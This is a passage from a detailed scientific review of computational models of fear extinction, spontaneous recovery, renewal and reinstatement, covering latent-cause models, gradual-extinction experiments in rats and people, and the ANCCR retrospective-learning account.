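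Gershman tested the theory on 90 people recruited online. They saw a food and the name of a restaurant, and predicted whether a customer would fall ill. For one group, one food caused illness in both restaurants and the other food never did. For a second group, each food caused illness in a different restaurant. For the third, both foods caused illness, but in only one restaurant. After 20 trials, the participants made predictions for old and new foods in old and new restaurants.

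Each group generalised as if it had inferred the corresponding role for the restaurants. People in the first group expected the harmful food to cause illness in a new restaurant too. Those in the second expected it mainly in the restaurant where the food had caused illness before, and those in the third were also suspicious of a new food in the bad restaurant. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's choices, compared with 0.88 for the additive hypothesis alone, 0.7 for the modulatory one and 0.5 for the irrelevant one. These correlations understate the model's advantage over the additive hypothesis, which failed badly for the second group. The experiment was a short game with no extinction phase, so it is better evidence about how people interpret contexts than about why fears return.

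Unlike the 2010 model, the new theory also fails to predict ABC renewal. Under the modulatory hypothesis, the tone has a separate weight in each room, and its weight is zero in a room the animal has never visited. The 2007 model failed for much the same reason. Gershman offers two possible repairs. The room could be evidence about a latent cause, as before, or the weight in a new room could start from the average of what the animal has experienced elsewhere. The theory also doesn't explain how an animal tells contexts from cues, which the pigeons that treated a screen colour as a context apparently had to learn.

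### Can such a model be wrong?

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the theorist's choice of assumptions. With α = 1 and three possible rooms, the probability of a new cause after the first missing shock in room B was 0.59, which suggests that the rat will mostly preserve its memory. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces the probability to 0.12, which suggests that the rat will mostly revise its memory instead. Keeping α at 1 but assuming ten possible rooms gives 0.40. Bayes' rule does not determine which assumptions are right for a rat.

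Gershman and colleagues list three ways for their model to produce ABC renewal. The rat may infer a new cause and expect some shocks by default, divide its belief between the old causes, or favour the training cause because training lasted longer. Because the model can produce ABC renewal in any of these ways, observing the effect gives the model little support.

Critics have made the same complaint about Bayesian models of the mind in general, arguing that a modeller can adjust the priors and likelihoods to fit almost any data. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics confuse a framework with a model. Experiments cannot refute the Bayesian framework, just as they cannot refute the general idea that thought arises from networks of simple units. A framework survives if it keeps producing useful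 models, but a specific model with stated assumptions can fail like any other hypothesis. Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than their rivals. In their view, the parts are easier to see because a Bayesian has to state the prior, while the designer of a neural network builds similar assumptions into its structure and learning rule.

The comparison with rivals is fair here, since Paskewitz and colleagues also chose their parameters by hand. But the reply only helps a model whose parameters were fixed before the test. Gershman's restaurant experiment meets this standard because he kept the parameters from his earlier simulations. The account of the hippocampus meets it less clearly, because Gershman and colleagues set α to 0 to match known results. Still, that one change had to reproduce both renewal and latent inhibition across several combinations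 of ages, which is harder than fitting a single result.

Latent-cause theories have also led to new experiments. They predict that less fear will return if shocks gradually become rarer than if they stop abruptly, and *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports this result in rats. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* later combined gradual extinction with a change of room, a test for which different versions of the theory make different predictions.

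## How latent-cause models handle delay and renewed exposure to the outcome

In the 2010 model, the Chinese restaurant process prior depends on how many trials have been assigned to each cause, but not on when they happened. The model therefore predicts that a rat in the extinction room will expect shock just as much a year after extinction as a minute after it, so it does not produce spontaneous recovery unless the theorist adds time as another feature. The model also has difficulty explaining reinstatement, because a shock without the tone adds one trial to one cause's count, and the prior for the next trial does not depend on which cause was active last.

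Gershman, Monfils, Norman and Niv added time to the theory in *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017). Their model still assumes one active cause per trial, but changes the prior and what the learner stores for each cause.

### A prior that fades with time

In the 2017 model, older trials count for less. Before each trial, the possible causes have these weights:

- Σ 1/(time since the trial), summed over all the trials the learner has attributed to an old cause
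- α for a new cause.

A trial one time unit ago adds 1 to its cause's weight, and a trial 20 units ago adds 0.05. In the published simulations, a day is 20 units and a month is 200. Dividing each cause's weight by the total gives that cause's prior probability.

The function 1/time produces spontaneous recovery because it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Just after extinction, the extinction trials are far more recent than the training trials. A month later, both sets are old and the difference in their ages hardly matters.

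Suppose a rat receives ten pairings of tone and shock, spaced one time unit apart. A day later it hears ten tones without shock, which it attributes to a separate cause. The table, calculated with the published α of 0.1, shows what the rat believes when it next hears the tone, before it knows whether a shock will follow.

| Delay after extinction | Training cause | Extinction cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|---|
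| 1 unit | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 20 units (a day) | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 200 units (a month) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 units | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

If the training cause predicts a shock of strength 1 and the others predict none, the shock the rat expects equals the probability it assigns to the training cause. This expectation triples within a day, even though nothing has happened. The simulations convert expectation into freezing with an S-shaped curve, which changes the size of the effects but not their order.

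The table also shows that the model predicts a decline in fear at long delays, whereas in animals recovery grows with longer delays. The decline occurs because every old cause loses weight while α stays the same, so the simulated rat increasingly attributes the tone to a new cause. A smaller α would postpone the decline but not prevent it.

*The computational nature of memory modification* concludes that recovery should never be complete, because the training cause can at most become as likely as the extinction cause. The formula supports this limit only if extinction has at least as many trials as training. After 20 training trials and 10 extinction trials, the training cause would eventually become more likely than the extinction cause. Recovery would still be incomplete, because the rat would still assign some probability to the extinction cause. Most experiments find partial recovery,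 but the paper cites a few in which recovery seemed complete and accepts that they contradict the theory.

### Two ways to remove an error

In the 2017 model, each cause has its own associative weight for each cue. A cause's prediction of the shock is the sum of its weights for the cues present, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. As in the 2010 model, the rat averages these predictions, weighting each by its belief in that cause.

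After a trial the rat has two problems, and each depends on the answer to the other. To judge which cause was active, it needs to know how well each cause's weights predicted the outcome. To adjust the weights, it needs to know which cause was active. The model alternates between them:

1. It keeps the weights fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate qₖ, the probability that cause k was active.
2. It keeps these probabilities fixed and adds ηqₖ(r − prediction of cause k) to the weight of each cue present under that cause, where η is the learning rate and r is the outcome.

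Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization. If α is 0, the rat infers only one cause and the model reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's. Otherwise the rat can remove a prediction error by changing the old weights, inferring a new cause, or both.

Between trials, the model repeats the two steps once per time unit, up to three times, as if the rat were ruminating on what had happened. Suppose three pairings with shock have given the tone a weight of 1, and a day later the rat hears the tone once without a shock. With the published settings, the rat's beliefs and weights change as follows.

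| Pass | Belief in training cause | Tone's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

At first the rat thinks a new cause is more likely. But each time it lowers the tone's weight, the missing shock becomes less surprising under the training cause, so the rat finds that cause more likely than before. By the third pass it favours the training cause and has cut the tone's weight by over a third.

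In latent-cause models, this process explains why a reminder before extinction can reduce relapse, as in the rat experiment described earlier. In the procedure developed by Marie Monfils, Daniela Schiller and their colleagues, the experimenter presents the feared cue once, waits between ten minutes and an hour, and then begins ordinary extinction. In the original experiments, fear returned less in both rats and people, and the benefit in people was still present a year later. The single cue presentation is physically the same as any other extinction trial, so the pause must account for the benefit.

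In the model, the pause gives the rat time for all three passes. The training cause then predicts a weaker shock, and the rat attributes the later extinction trials to that cause and unlearns the fear. Without a pause, the rat has time for only one pass. After a very long pause, the prior favours a new cause again. The model's timescale only loosely matches the experiments. At 20 units to a day, the simulated pauses of 3 and 100 units correspond to nearly four hours and five days, but in the experiments a pause of six hours was already too long.

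The model can explain two of the failures to reproduce the benefit. In one, the memory was 29 days old instead of one day old, and in the other, extinction took place in a very different box from training. The model also predicts that distracting the animal during the pause would remove the benefit. That experiment would test the supposed rumination more directly.

The same equations predict when ordinary extinction should erase fear. If the first unshocked tone comes one time unit after ten pairings, the rat initially gives the training cause a probability of 0.94, so it mostly unlearns the fear. This agrees with the evidence, mentioned earlier, that extinction within minutes of learning can erase fear.

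### A shock without the tone

In *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, Huang, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) use the 2017 model to explain reinstatement. After extinction, a shock without the tone can bring back fear in two ways. It can strengthen the animal's belief that a cause from training is active, and some of this belief carries over to the next tone because the prior favours recent causes. It can also raise the room's weight under whichever causes the animal thinks are active, so the animal expects shocks in that room with or without a tone.

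In the usual latent-cause explanation, the shock changes the animal's belief because it is evidence that the dangerous situation has returned. In the 2017 equations, this evidence is weaker than that explanation suggests. Each cause predicts the shock from the cues present, so without the tone, a training cause predicts it only through the room's weight. If the animal learned mainly about the tone, the shock is almost as surprising under the training cause as under the extinction cause.

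When Huang and colleagues fitted the model to the typical freezing of healthy 12-month-old mice, the simulated animal attributed the shock to causes it had formed during extinction and raised the room's weight under those causes. Paskewitz and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the shock cancels the room's inhibition. The real mice froze more during the tone than in the minute before it, so fear of the room alone cannot explain their reinstatement. But the revised Rescorla–Wagner model also predicts this difference, because the tone keeps some of its original strength.

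### Beliefs that drift back to equality

Cochran and Cisler also give each latent state its own weights, and their learner creates a state when surprising outcomes push the running total q, described earlier, past a threshold. But it keeps no record of when past trials occurred. Instead, its beliefs become less certain during a delay. If p is its belief in a state at the last trial and L is the number of states, its belief after n time steps is

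(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹p + [1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹]/L

where γ, set to 0.05 in the simulations, controls how readily the learner expects the state to change. As n grows, the influence of p disappears and every state ends up with a probability of 1/L.

Suppose the learner has a training state and an extinction state, and its belief in the training state is 0.09 when extinction ends, as in the first table. This belief rises to 0.34 after 20 steps and 0.50 after 200, then stays there. The response recovers to about halfway between its strengths at the end of training and at the end of extinction. In the 2017 model, the same rat's expectation peaks at about a third and then falls.

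The difference comes from how each model uses time and trial counts. In the 2017 model, further extinction trials reduce long-term recovery because they give the extinction cause more weight. In Cochran and Cisler's model, recovery after a long delay depends on the number of states the learner has and their stored values. Delay alone never creates a new state, so recovery does not fade. However, a learner with three states would give the training state a probability of only a third.

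The model treats a change of room as an infinitely long delay, which makes all existing states equally likely. A fear learned under a single state therefore transfers fully to a new room, as it usually does in rats. But after extinction, returning to the training room has the same effect on belief as entering an unfamiliar one, so the model does not predict stronger renewal in the training room (ABA) than in a new room (ABC).

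In Cochran and Cisler's simulations, a delay before retraining strengthened the return of responding in their own model but not in the 2017 model, even though they used the same α, learning rate and variances as the 2017 paper's simulation of spontaneous recovery. The schedule of trials is probably the reason. In a similar simulation of renewal, the 2017 model assigned training, extinction and retraining to one cause, so it had no separate training value to recover. The worked examples show how easily this can happen. The rat's initial belief in the training cause was 0.39 after three pairings and a day's wait, but 0.94 after ten pairings and no wait. The comparison therefore shows that the 2017 model produces recovery only under some schedules, and other parameters might have changed the outcome.

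### People who update, forget or remember

People differ widely in how much an old expectation returns. Pisupati, Berwian and colleagues (2023), in *Human Inductive Biases for Aversive Continual Learning*, asked whether these differences reflect different assumptions about how the world changes. In their online task, participants saw two angry faces and regularly rated how likely a scream was to follow each one. During training, a scream followed one face on half its trials and never followed the other. Extinction then consisted of 30 trials without screams. After about 15 minutes on another task, participants saw the faces again without screams, and then the screams resumed.

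The analysis included 44 people. Five had not learned to tell the faces apart, and two did not fit any group. The researchers grouped the others by how their ratings changed between the end of extinction and the test after the break.

| Group | People | Change in ratings after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 16 | Little change for either face |
| Forgetting | 12 | Rise for both faces |
| Remembering | 9 | Rise only for the face once paired with the scream |

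The remembering group stopped expecting screams faster than the updating group during extinction, and relearned faster when the screams resumed, as a learner should if it sets an old association aside and later retrieves it. These results are more informative than the group's recovery at test, which is not itself evidence for the theory because the test defined the groups. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* makes the same prediction for patients: forming a safe cause should reduce fear quickly but leave a risk of relapse, while revising the old cause should work slowly and last longer.

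Pisupati and colleagues reproduced each pattern with a different prior. An ordinary restaurant prior produced updating. When past trials lost weight quickly, the simulated learner forgot both faces during the break and started again from an even chance of a scream. To reproduce remembering, they added a level in which the learner groups latent causes into contexts that tend to persist and can return, and they gave this learner a bias towards expecting screams.

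The updating simulation kept the association between face and scream. It had separate causes for "face with scream" and "face without scream", and its predicted probability of a scream fell as the scream-free cause became more common. The remembering simulation inferred the same causes but assigned the extinction trials to a context without screams. After the break, it assigned some probability to each context, so its predicted probability of a scream rose again. A slow decline without recovery therefore need not mean that a learner has erased an old value.

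The researchers chose the parameters by hand and compared only the general shapes of the curves. The simulations show that these priors can produce the three patterns, but they do not show that the participants held these priors.

### Holding on to bad events

The same laboratory then fitted competing models to each person's ratings. In *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues (2024) propose that latent causes involving harm fade more slowly than safe ones, perhaps because people mentally replay bad experiences. In their model, a cause's trial count shrinks on each later trial by the factor

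γ + (1 − γ) × ω × P(scream | cause)

γ is the ordinary retention rate (1 means no decay), and ω sets how strongly people protect harmful causes from decay. With γ = 0.95 and ω = 0.8, a cause that produces a scream half the time keeps 97% of its count per trial, whereas a safe cause keeps 95%. The model represents the long break as 34 trials. By the end of the break, the harmful cause has kept about 36% of its count and the safe one 17%, so the harmful cause's strength relative to the safe one has doubled. The harmful cause can overtake a safe cause that had more trials, whereas in the 2017 model delay only evens out the difference in the causes' ages.

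Berwian and colleagues tested the idea on 213 people, using a similar task in which a picture of a moon sometimes preceded a scream and a picture of a candle never did. Of these people, 127 showed recovery specific to the moon. They compared seven models, including alternatives based on ordinary decay, greater salience of screams and loss of attention to familiar pictures. Only the selective-maintenance model reproduced both the average amount of recovery and the rapid relearning. An earlier hierarchical model of returning contexts predicted too little recovery and fitted the data worse.

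The results for individuals are weaker. Ordinary decay was the better model for 151 of the 213 people, after allowing for the extra parameter in selective maintenance. Of the 62 people better described by selective maintenance, 45 were in the recovery group, but the fitted model predicted recovery in only about half of that group. Selective maintenance may be one of several mechanisms, or it may matter only for some people.

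To test whether the parameters could be estimated reliably, the researchers simulated ratings with known parameter values and fitted the model to them. The true and recovered values correlated at 0.98 for γ but only 0.69 for ω. This is because almost nothing decays when γ is close to 1, so ω has no visible effect. The combined quantity (1 − γ)ω was much easier to recover, with a correlation of 0.96. But the most direct support for the proposal, a higher ω in people with recovery than in those without it (p = 0.039), depends on the less reliable parameter.

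Good parameter recovery shows that the task can reveal a parameter's value if the model is correct, but not that the model is correct. Berwian and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish selective maintenance from the faster fading of inhibition proposed by Paskewitz and colleagues. Both accounts predict that learned safety will weaken sooner than learned danger, although only one of them needs latent causes.

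### Reinstatement in mice with Alzheimer's-like mutations

Huang and colleagues used the 2017 model to look for changes in learning that ordinary measures of behaviour might miss. They studied 98 male mice aged 6 or 12 months. About half carried mutations that cause amyloid plaques to build up in the brain, as happens in Alzheimer's disease. Each mouse received three pairings of a tone and a shock, then a test, 29 extinction trials over two days and a second test. Three days later it received a stronger shock without the tone, and it had a final test the next day. Every stage took place in the same box.

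At the final test, healthy mice froze about as much as they had after training, while the mutant mice froze less than before (p < 0.001 for the difference between groups). Huang and colleagues describe this as weaker reinstatement. However, the groups did not differ significantly in freezing at the final test itself. The mutants had frozen more than the healthy mice after training, so a similar amount of freezing at the end was a smaller share of their earlier level. The mutants' fear also rose after the shock, as it did in every group.

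The researchers attribute the mutants' results mainly to two parameters. One is α, which was lower in mutants at both ages. A lower α makes an animal less likely to infer a new cause. The other is how much variation an animal expects in the cues from a single cause, which was lower in mutants only at 12 months. An animal that expects little variation can infer a new cause after a small change in what it observes.

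These tendencies have opposite effects, but the researchers argue that they dominate at different times. When the tone first came without a shock, a low α made the mutants keep attributing it to the training cause, and they froze more. Later, α mattered less because the mice had already had many trials. The low expected variation then led the older mutants to infer the extra causes mentioned earlier, which had low weights and reduced the influence of the old causes.

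This explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. The model has ten adjustable parameters, but each mouse contributed only 36 trials. The parameter comparisons cover 65 of the 98 mice, and the fitting procedure excluded animals whose freezing the model could not match closely enough. Estimates of α and the expected variation rose and fell together, and Huang and colleagues say that their solutions may not be unique. The model also underestimated reinstatement in the older healthy mice, which is part of the difference it was meant to explain.

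The fitted effect of time also varied widely. Huang and colleagues replaced 1/time with 1/timeᵍ and estimated g for each animal. In fits to the typical freezing of each group, g ranged from 0.05 to 1.10. A trial from the day before counts for 86% as much as one from a single time unit ago when g is 0.05, but only 4% as much when g is 1.10. Because the effect of delay differs so much between fits, the good match to freezing is weak support for the model's account of time.

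The researchers looked for the same problem in a maze task. Mice learned where an escape box was, then the researchers moved it to the opposite side of the maze and later moved it back. Healthy mice often checked both places, while mutants more often searched around the edge, hole by hole. This fits the idea that the mutants had trouble keeping two competing memories. If a single tendency to misclassify experiences caused both results, mice with weaker reinstatement should also have done worse on the maze measure, but the two scores were uncorrelated at both ages.

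## Gradual extinction as a test of latent-cause models

According to latent-cause models, standard extinction leaves the original fear intact because the shock stops abruptly, which leads the animal to infer a new cause. If the experimenter instead withdraws the shock in small enough steps, the animal should keep attributing the trials to the training cause and revise what it learned about that cause until it no longer expects a shock. Less fear should then return, even though the animal receives more shocks than in standard extinction.

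### Why the size of the error matters

Suppose the old cause predicts a shock of strength w, and a new cause predicts none. Shocks vary around either prediction with a standard deviation σ of 0.4, and before each trial the old cause is ten times as probable as a new one. After a shock of strength r, the odds in favour of the old cause are

10 × exp[−(r − w)²/2σ²] / exp[−r²/2σ²]

The table applies this formula to a rat trained with shocks of 0.8 milliamps (mA), which count as strength 1. In the gradual schedule, the rat gets enough trials at each strength for the old cause's prediction to adjust to it before the next step.

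| Change in the shock | Old cause predicts | Rat receives | Probability of the old cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, 0.8 mA to none | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Gradual, 0.8 to 0.4 mA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Gradual, 0.4 to 0.2 mA | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Gradual, 0.2 to 0.1 mA | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.91 |
| Gradual, 0.1 mA to none | 0.125 | 0 | 0.90 |

Each halving puts the new shock midway between the predictions of the old and new causes. The shock is then equally consistent with both, so the rat keeps attributing it to the more common cause. By the last step, the old memory has lost most of its strength, and the old cause predicts such a weak shock that its absence is hardly surprising. After an abrupt stop, the new cause is more probable from the first trial, and most of the learning applies to it.

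In temporal-difference learning, errors of any size change the tone's single value, and a few extra shocks during extinction can only leave it higher. The revised Rescorla–Wagner model, in which the room becomes a safety signal, also predicts no benefit from gradual extinction, at least in its simple two-cue form. With equal learning rates, the tone keeps half its strength whether the expected shock falls from 1 to 0 in one step or four.

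### Shocks that become rarer

The experiments in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) varied how often the shock came and kept its strength constant. Each rat first heard three tones that ended in a shock. A day later, in the same box, it heard 24 more tones on one of three schedules:

- In standard extinction there were no shocks.
- In gradual extinction, shocks followed tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became rarer.
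- In gradual-reverse extinction, shocks followed tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before they stopped.

The schedules with shocks differ in the position of a single shock, which follows tone 3 in one and tone 13 in the other. No rat received a shock after any of the last nine tones.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the tone's value in the plain model is 0.08 after standard extinction, 0.18 after gradual extinction and 0.20 after the reverse schedule. The model therefore predicts that the standard group will be the least afraid at every later test.

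One experiment tested spontaneous recovery after 30 days. The other gave the rats two shocks without the tone a day after extinction and tested reinstatement the next day. The table shows the average percentage of time the rats spent freezing during the last four tones of extinction and the four test tones.

| Group | Rats | End of extinction | 30 days later | Rats | End of extinction | After reminder shocks |
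|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 24 | 28 | 8 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 16 | 30 | 22 | 12 | 26 | 32 |
| Gradual-reverse | 15 | 27 | 34 | 12 | 23 | 56 |

The recovery experiment also included a test one day after extinction, in which the standard group froze less than the other two groups (p < 0.001), as the plain model predicts. By day 30, the gradual group froze least. A learner with a single stored value can't produce this change in order, because ordinary forgetting would shrink all three groups' values by the same proportion.

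The reinstatement result is much larger than the result at 30 days. At 30 days, the gradual group was only six percentage points below the standard group, whose fear had risen just four points since extinction. In the reinstatement test, the gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so some of its advantage came from lower fear of the box. The percentages are those published in 2013. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) corrected an error in the published results but kept the conclusion about reinstatement.

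### What the model needed to explain the result

Latent-cause theory had inspired these experiments, but the existing 2010 model could not reproduce their results because its predictions do not depend on the order of trials. Rats on either extinction schedule that included shocks had received eight shocks in 27 trials by the end of extinction, so the model makes the same predictions for both schedules.

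The revised model in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* makes four additional assumptions:

- Recent trials count for more, as in the 2017 model, but here their weight shrinks exponentially and every old cause keeps a small baseline weight, so it can always return.
- The rat updates each cause's tendency to produce shocks by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.4 after a shock and 0.2 after an omission.
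- Between sessions, the rat settles on the most probable grouping of its past trials and discards the alternatives.
- The rat tends to repeat its last response whatever it now expects, with a probability of 0.7 in the simulations.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the order of the shocks matters only slightly. Suppose the rat attributes everything to one cause. When the final run of nine omissions begins, the rat expects a shock with probability 0.55 after the gradual schedule and 0.70 after the reverse schedule, so the omissions surprise it less in the gradual case. Over the whole session, the gradual sequence is only about 2.4 times as probable as the reverse sequence under a single cause.

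The assumption about sessions amplifies this small difference. After gradual extinction, the simulated rat commits to one cause for both training and extinction. After the reverse schedule, it commits to two, a dangerous cause for the trials with shocks and a safe cause for the others. When Song, Jones and colleagues let the rat keep its uncertainty between sessions, hardly any fear returned in the reverse group. Without the time-dependent prior, fear did not recover in any group after 30 days. Removing the tendency to repeat responses made the recovered fear disappear by the second test tone.

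The assumptions each have some independent support, but the researchers added them because the model could not fit the data without them, and they tuned the parameters to match the results. Even so, the model orders the groups correctly but fails to predict the overall rise in the rats' fear after the reverse schedule. The model is more useful for its new predictions. For instance, if settling on one explanation takes time, running extinction and the reinstatement test in a single day should reduce the fear that returns in the reverse group. The model also predicted that weakening the shocks in steps would prevent relapse, provided the first steps were small.

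### Shocks that become weaker

Two years later, Nicholas Kennedy, Jessica Lee and colleagues reported six experiments with weakening shocks in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024). They took their predictions from simulations of Cochran and Cisler's model.

The rats, about eight per group, first received four pairings of a tone with a 0.8 mA shock. Over the next three days, the gradual groups received eight pairings a day, at 0.4 mA, then 0.2 mA, then 0.1 mA. The standard groups heard the same number of tones without shocks. All the rats then heard tones alone for one to six days and were tested at least two weeks later. The reinstatement test followed a day later, after two 0.5 mA shocks without the tone.

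The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between groups in units of standard deviation. A d of 0.8 counts as large.

| Experiment | Added to the comparison of gradual and standard extinction | Spontaneous recovery | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Less after gradual (d = 1.16) | Not tested |
| 2 | Rats that stayed in their home cages for the first three days | No significant difference | Less after gradual (d = 0.63) |
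| 3 | The same weaker shocks in scrambled order | No significant difference | Less after gradual (d = 1.33) |
| 4 | An immediate drop to 0.1 mA | Less after gradual (d = 0.98) | No significant difference |
| 5 | A change of room before extinction | Depended on the room (d = 1.26) | Not tested |
| 6 | A three-week delay before extinction | Depended on the delay (d = 2.33) | Depended on the delay (d = 2.27) |

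In Experiments 2 to 4, gradual extinction helped on only one of the two tests, and which one varied. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the missing effects in Experiments 2 and 3 to low spontaneous recovery in every extinction group, which left little room for a difference, and the one in Experiment 4 to variation between rats. These explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known. Groups of eight also give imprecise estimates. In Experiment 1, the 95% confidence interval for d ran from 0.04 to 2.28.

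A pooled analysis of the ordinary gradual and standard groups from all six experiments (46 and 47 rats, respectively) gives firmer evidence. The two groups froze about equally at the end of extinction, but the gradual group froze less at the recovery test (d = 0.89, 95% CI 0.48 to 1.30).

The scrambled group in Experiment 3 received almost the same weak shocks as the gradual group, but with the three strengths mixed within each day. Its fear returned as much as the standard group's, so exposure to weak shocks does not explain the benefit of gradual extinction. In the simulation, the learner added a new state when the scrambled shocks stopped. Other latent-cause models need not predict a new state. In the worked example above, with a learning rate of 0.3, scrambled shocks would leave the old cause predicting a strength of about 0.3, and the first missing shock would still favour that cause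 by more than seven to one.

Experiment 4 tested whether the rats had simply come to think of the shock as mild. If so, dropping straight to 0.1 mA should have worked as well as the gradual steps. Neither one nor three days of 0.1 mA shocks reduced spontaneous recovery. In the worked example, the old cause has a probability of 0.49 after this drop, so a rat would be about equally likely to infer a new cause.

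Popik and colleagues had earlier found that weak shocks did reduce relapse, but they trained their rats at 0.5 mA. On the same scale, a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 mA leaves the old cause with a probability of 0.83. Kennedy and colleagues treat the contrast as very strong evidence that the size of the error matters. This overstates the evidence, because the two studies came from different laboratories and could have differed in other ways.

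None of the experiments measured prediction errors directly. In the reviews published with *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, one reviewer asked for independent evidence that a weaker shock produces a smaller error than no shock. The researchers replied that the standard test requires each rat to experience both changes, and the larger error might then make the rat infer a new state for everything. They relied instead on the match between their results and the simulations.

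They also suggest how the brain might register large errors. The locus coeruleus, a small group of neurons that release noradrenaline, responds when an expected outcome is missing, and its signals can change which hippocampal neurons are active. An abrupt stop might therefore prompt the hippocampus to store a separate memory. This would fit the proposal described earlier, also made in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, that the hippocampus helps to infer new causes. Kennedy and colleagues did not record from either region.

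### A different room or a long delay

Cochran and Cisler's model predicted the results of the first four experiments, but the last two contradicted it. In the model, only surprising outcomes can lead the learner to add a state, so gradual extinction should work just as well in a new room or after several weeks.

In Experiment 5, half the rats learned the fear in room A and half in room B. All then had extinction and the recovery test in room A. Gradual extinction reduced recovery in rats that had stayed in one room, but rats that had changed rooms froze more after gradual than after standard extinction. Experiment 6 kept the room the same and began extinction either one day or about three weeks after training. Gradual extinction again reduced recovery when it began after one day, but appeared to increase it after the longer delay. Both conclusions rest on statistical interactions, which show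 that the effect of gradual extinction changed with the room and the delay, but don't separately establish that it was harmful in either case.

Models that treat the room as evidence about the active cause can explain why the benefit disappears. A weaker shock might not be surprising enough to suggest a new cause in the training room, but it might be in a different room. The 2017 model explains the effect of delay through its prior. With the published settings, the training cause has about twice the weight of a new cause one day after four pairings, but only about a tenth of a new cause's weight after three weeks. The rat would then probably attribute the 0.4 mA shocks to a new cause, and the memory of the 0.8 mA shocks would survive.

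The reversal is harder to explain. If both groups store extinction under a new cause, the original fear should survive equally well in both. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the rats given gradual extinction in Experiment 5 had stored shocks under several causes, which gave the fear more ways to return. But the later steps were still small, so the rats should have unlearned the shocks stored under the new cause. Experiment 5 also has a simpler explanation. Among the rats that changed rooms, those given standard extinction had never been shocked in the test room, whereas those given gradual extinction had received 24 shocks there. This can't explain Experiment 6, where every rat learned the fear in the test room, so the delay result is better evidence against Cochran and Cisler's model.

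The delay result also fits the earlier evidence that prompt extinction can erase fear. Song and colleagues cite experiments by Myers and colleagues in which much more fear returned when extinction began 24 or 72 hours after training than when it began within an hour. *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* reports that rats still show strong renewal when extinction begins long after training.

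### Failures and tests in people

Some animal experiments found no benefit from gradual extinction. Rescorla found that it protected against reinstatement less well than standard extinction. Song and colleagues suggest that the 0.5 mA reminder shocks in that experiment may have been too weak to frighten the animals. But Kennedy and colleagues found a benefit in two experiments with reminder shocks of the same strength, so this explanation now looks doubtful. Kehoe and White gradually weakened the outcome in rabbits that had learned an eyelid response, and the response still recovered between sessions.

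The results in people are inconsistent. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, taught 31 volunteers in virtual reality that a spider predicted a blast of air to the neck. After reminder blasts the next day, the gradual-extinction group startled less at the spider, relative to a harmless scorpion, than the standard-extinction group. Gradual extinction had no such benefit for sweating or conscious expectations, and sweating had not declined during extinction.

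*Limitations of occasional reinforced extinction to alleviate spontaneous recovery and reinstatement effects* (Quintero Felipe, Flores and colleagues, 2022) reports three larger experiments, two on spontaneous recovery and one on reinstatement, that found no benefit from gradual extinction. The outcome became steadily rarer and was then absent for the last 32 presentations of the cue. The researchers conclude that their results fit new learning better than a weakening of the old fear.

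*The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) tested the three schedules from the 2013 rat experiments on 108 people. The study could not determine whether gradual extinction reduced renewal, because the gradual group was still responding at the end of extinction. Participants' ratings suggest that they kept responding because they expected another shock. The gaps between shocks had grown by one trial each time, so the next shock would have been due on trial 21. Participants' expectation of a shock rose until then and fell only when none came. In the reverse group, expectations rose at trial 16, when another shock would also have fit the pattern.

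The size of the errors therefore depends on more than the schedule. Someone who has worked out the pattern is surprised when it breaks, even if the experimenter meant the shocks to end unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also changed the colour of the screen between training and extinction to test renewal, and this change may have worked against gradual extinction. If people treat the colour as a context, they were in much the same position as the rats in Experiment 5 that changed rooms, and gradual extinction didn't help those rats.

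Some of the successes can also be explained without a change to the old memory. Bouton, Woods and Pineño found that occasional food during extinction slowed relearning, as in the lever-pressing experiment described earlier. They proposed that the rats had learned that one rewarded trial need not lead to another. This could explain slow relearning, and perhaps weaker reinstatement, but not the lower fear after 30 days in the 2013 experiment, because no shock preceded the test. A different interpretation, that gradual extinction lowers the rate of outcomes, could apply to that result too.

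## Erasing a memory by giving the outcome without the cue

The suggestion that gradual extinction only lowers the expected rate of outcomes comes from a third account of relapse, the ANCCR model (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), which Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this model, an animal stores what came before the outcome, not what follows a cue. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Jeong and a larger team use the model to predict that giving the outcome without the cue, which they call retrospective extinction, will erase a memory that standard extinction leaves intact.

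### Learning backwards from the outcome

Temporal-difference and latent-cause learners store forward predictions, such as how likely food is after a tone. ANCCR stores the backward probability P(cue←outcome), the share of outcomes that the cue preceded. If a tone comes before every food delivery but only one tone in ten is followed by food, the forward probability is 10% and the backward probability is 100%.

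To decide whether to respond to the tone, the animal still needs the forward probability. It calculates this with Bayes' rule:

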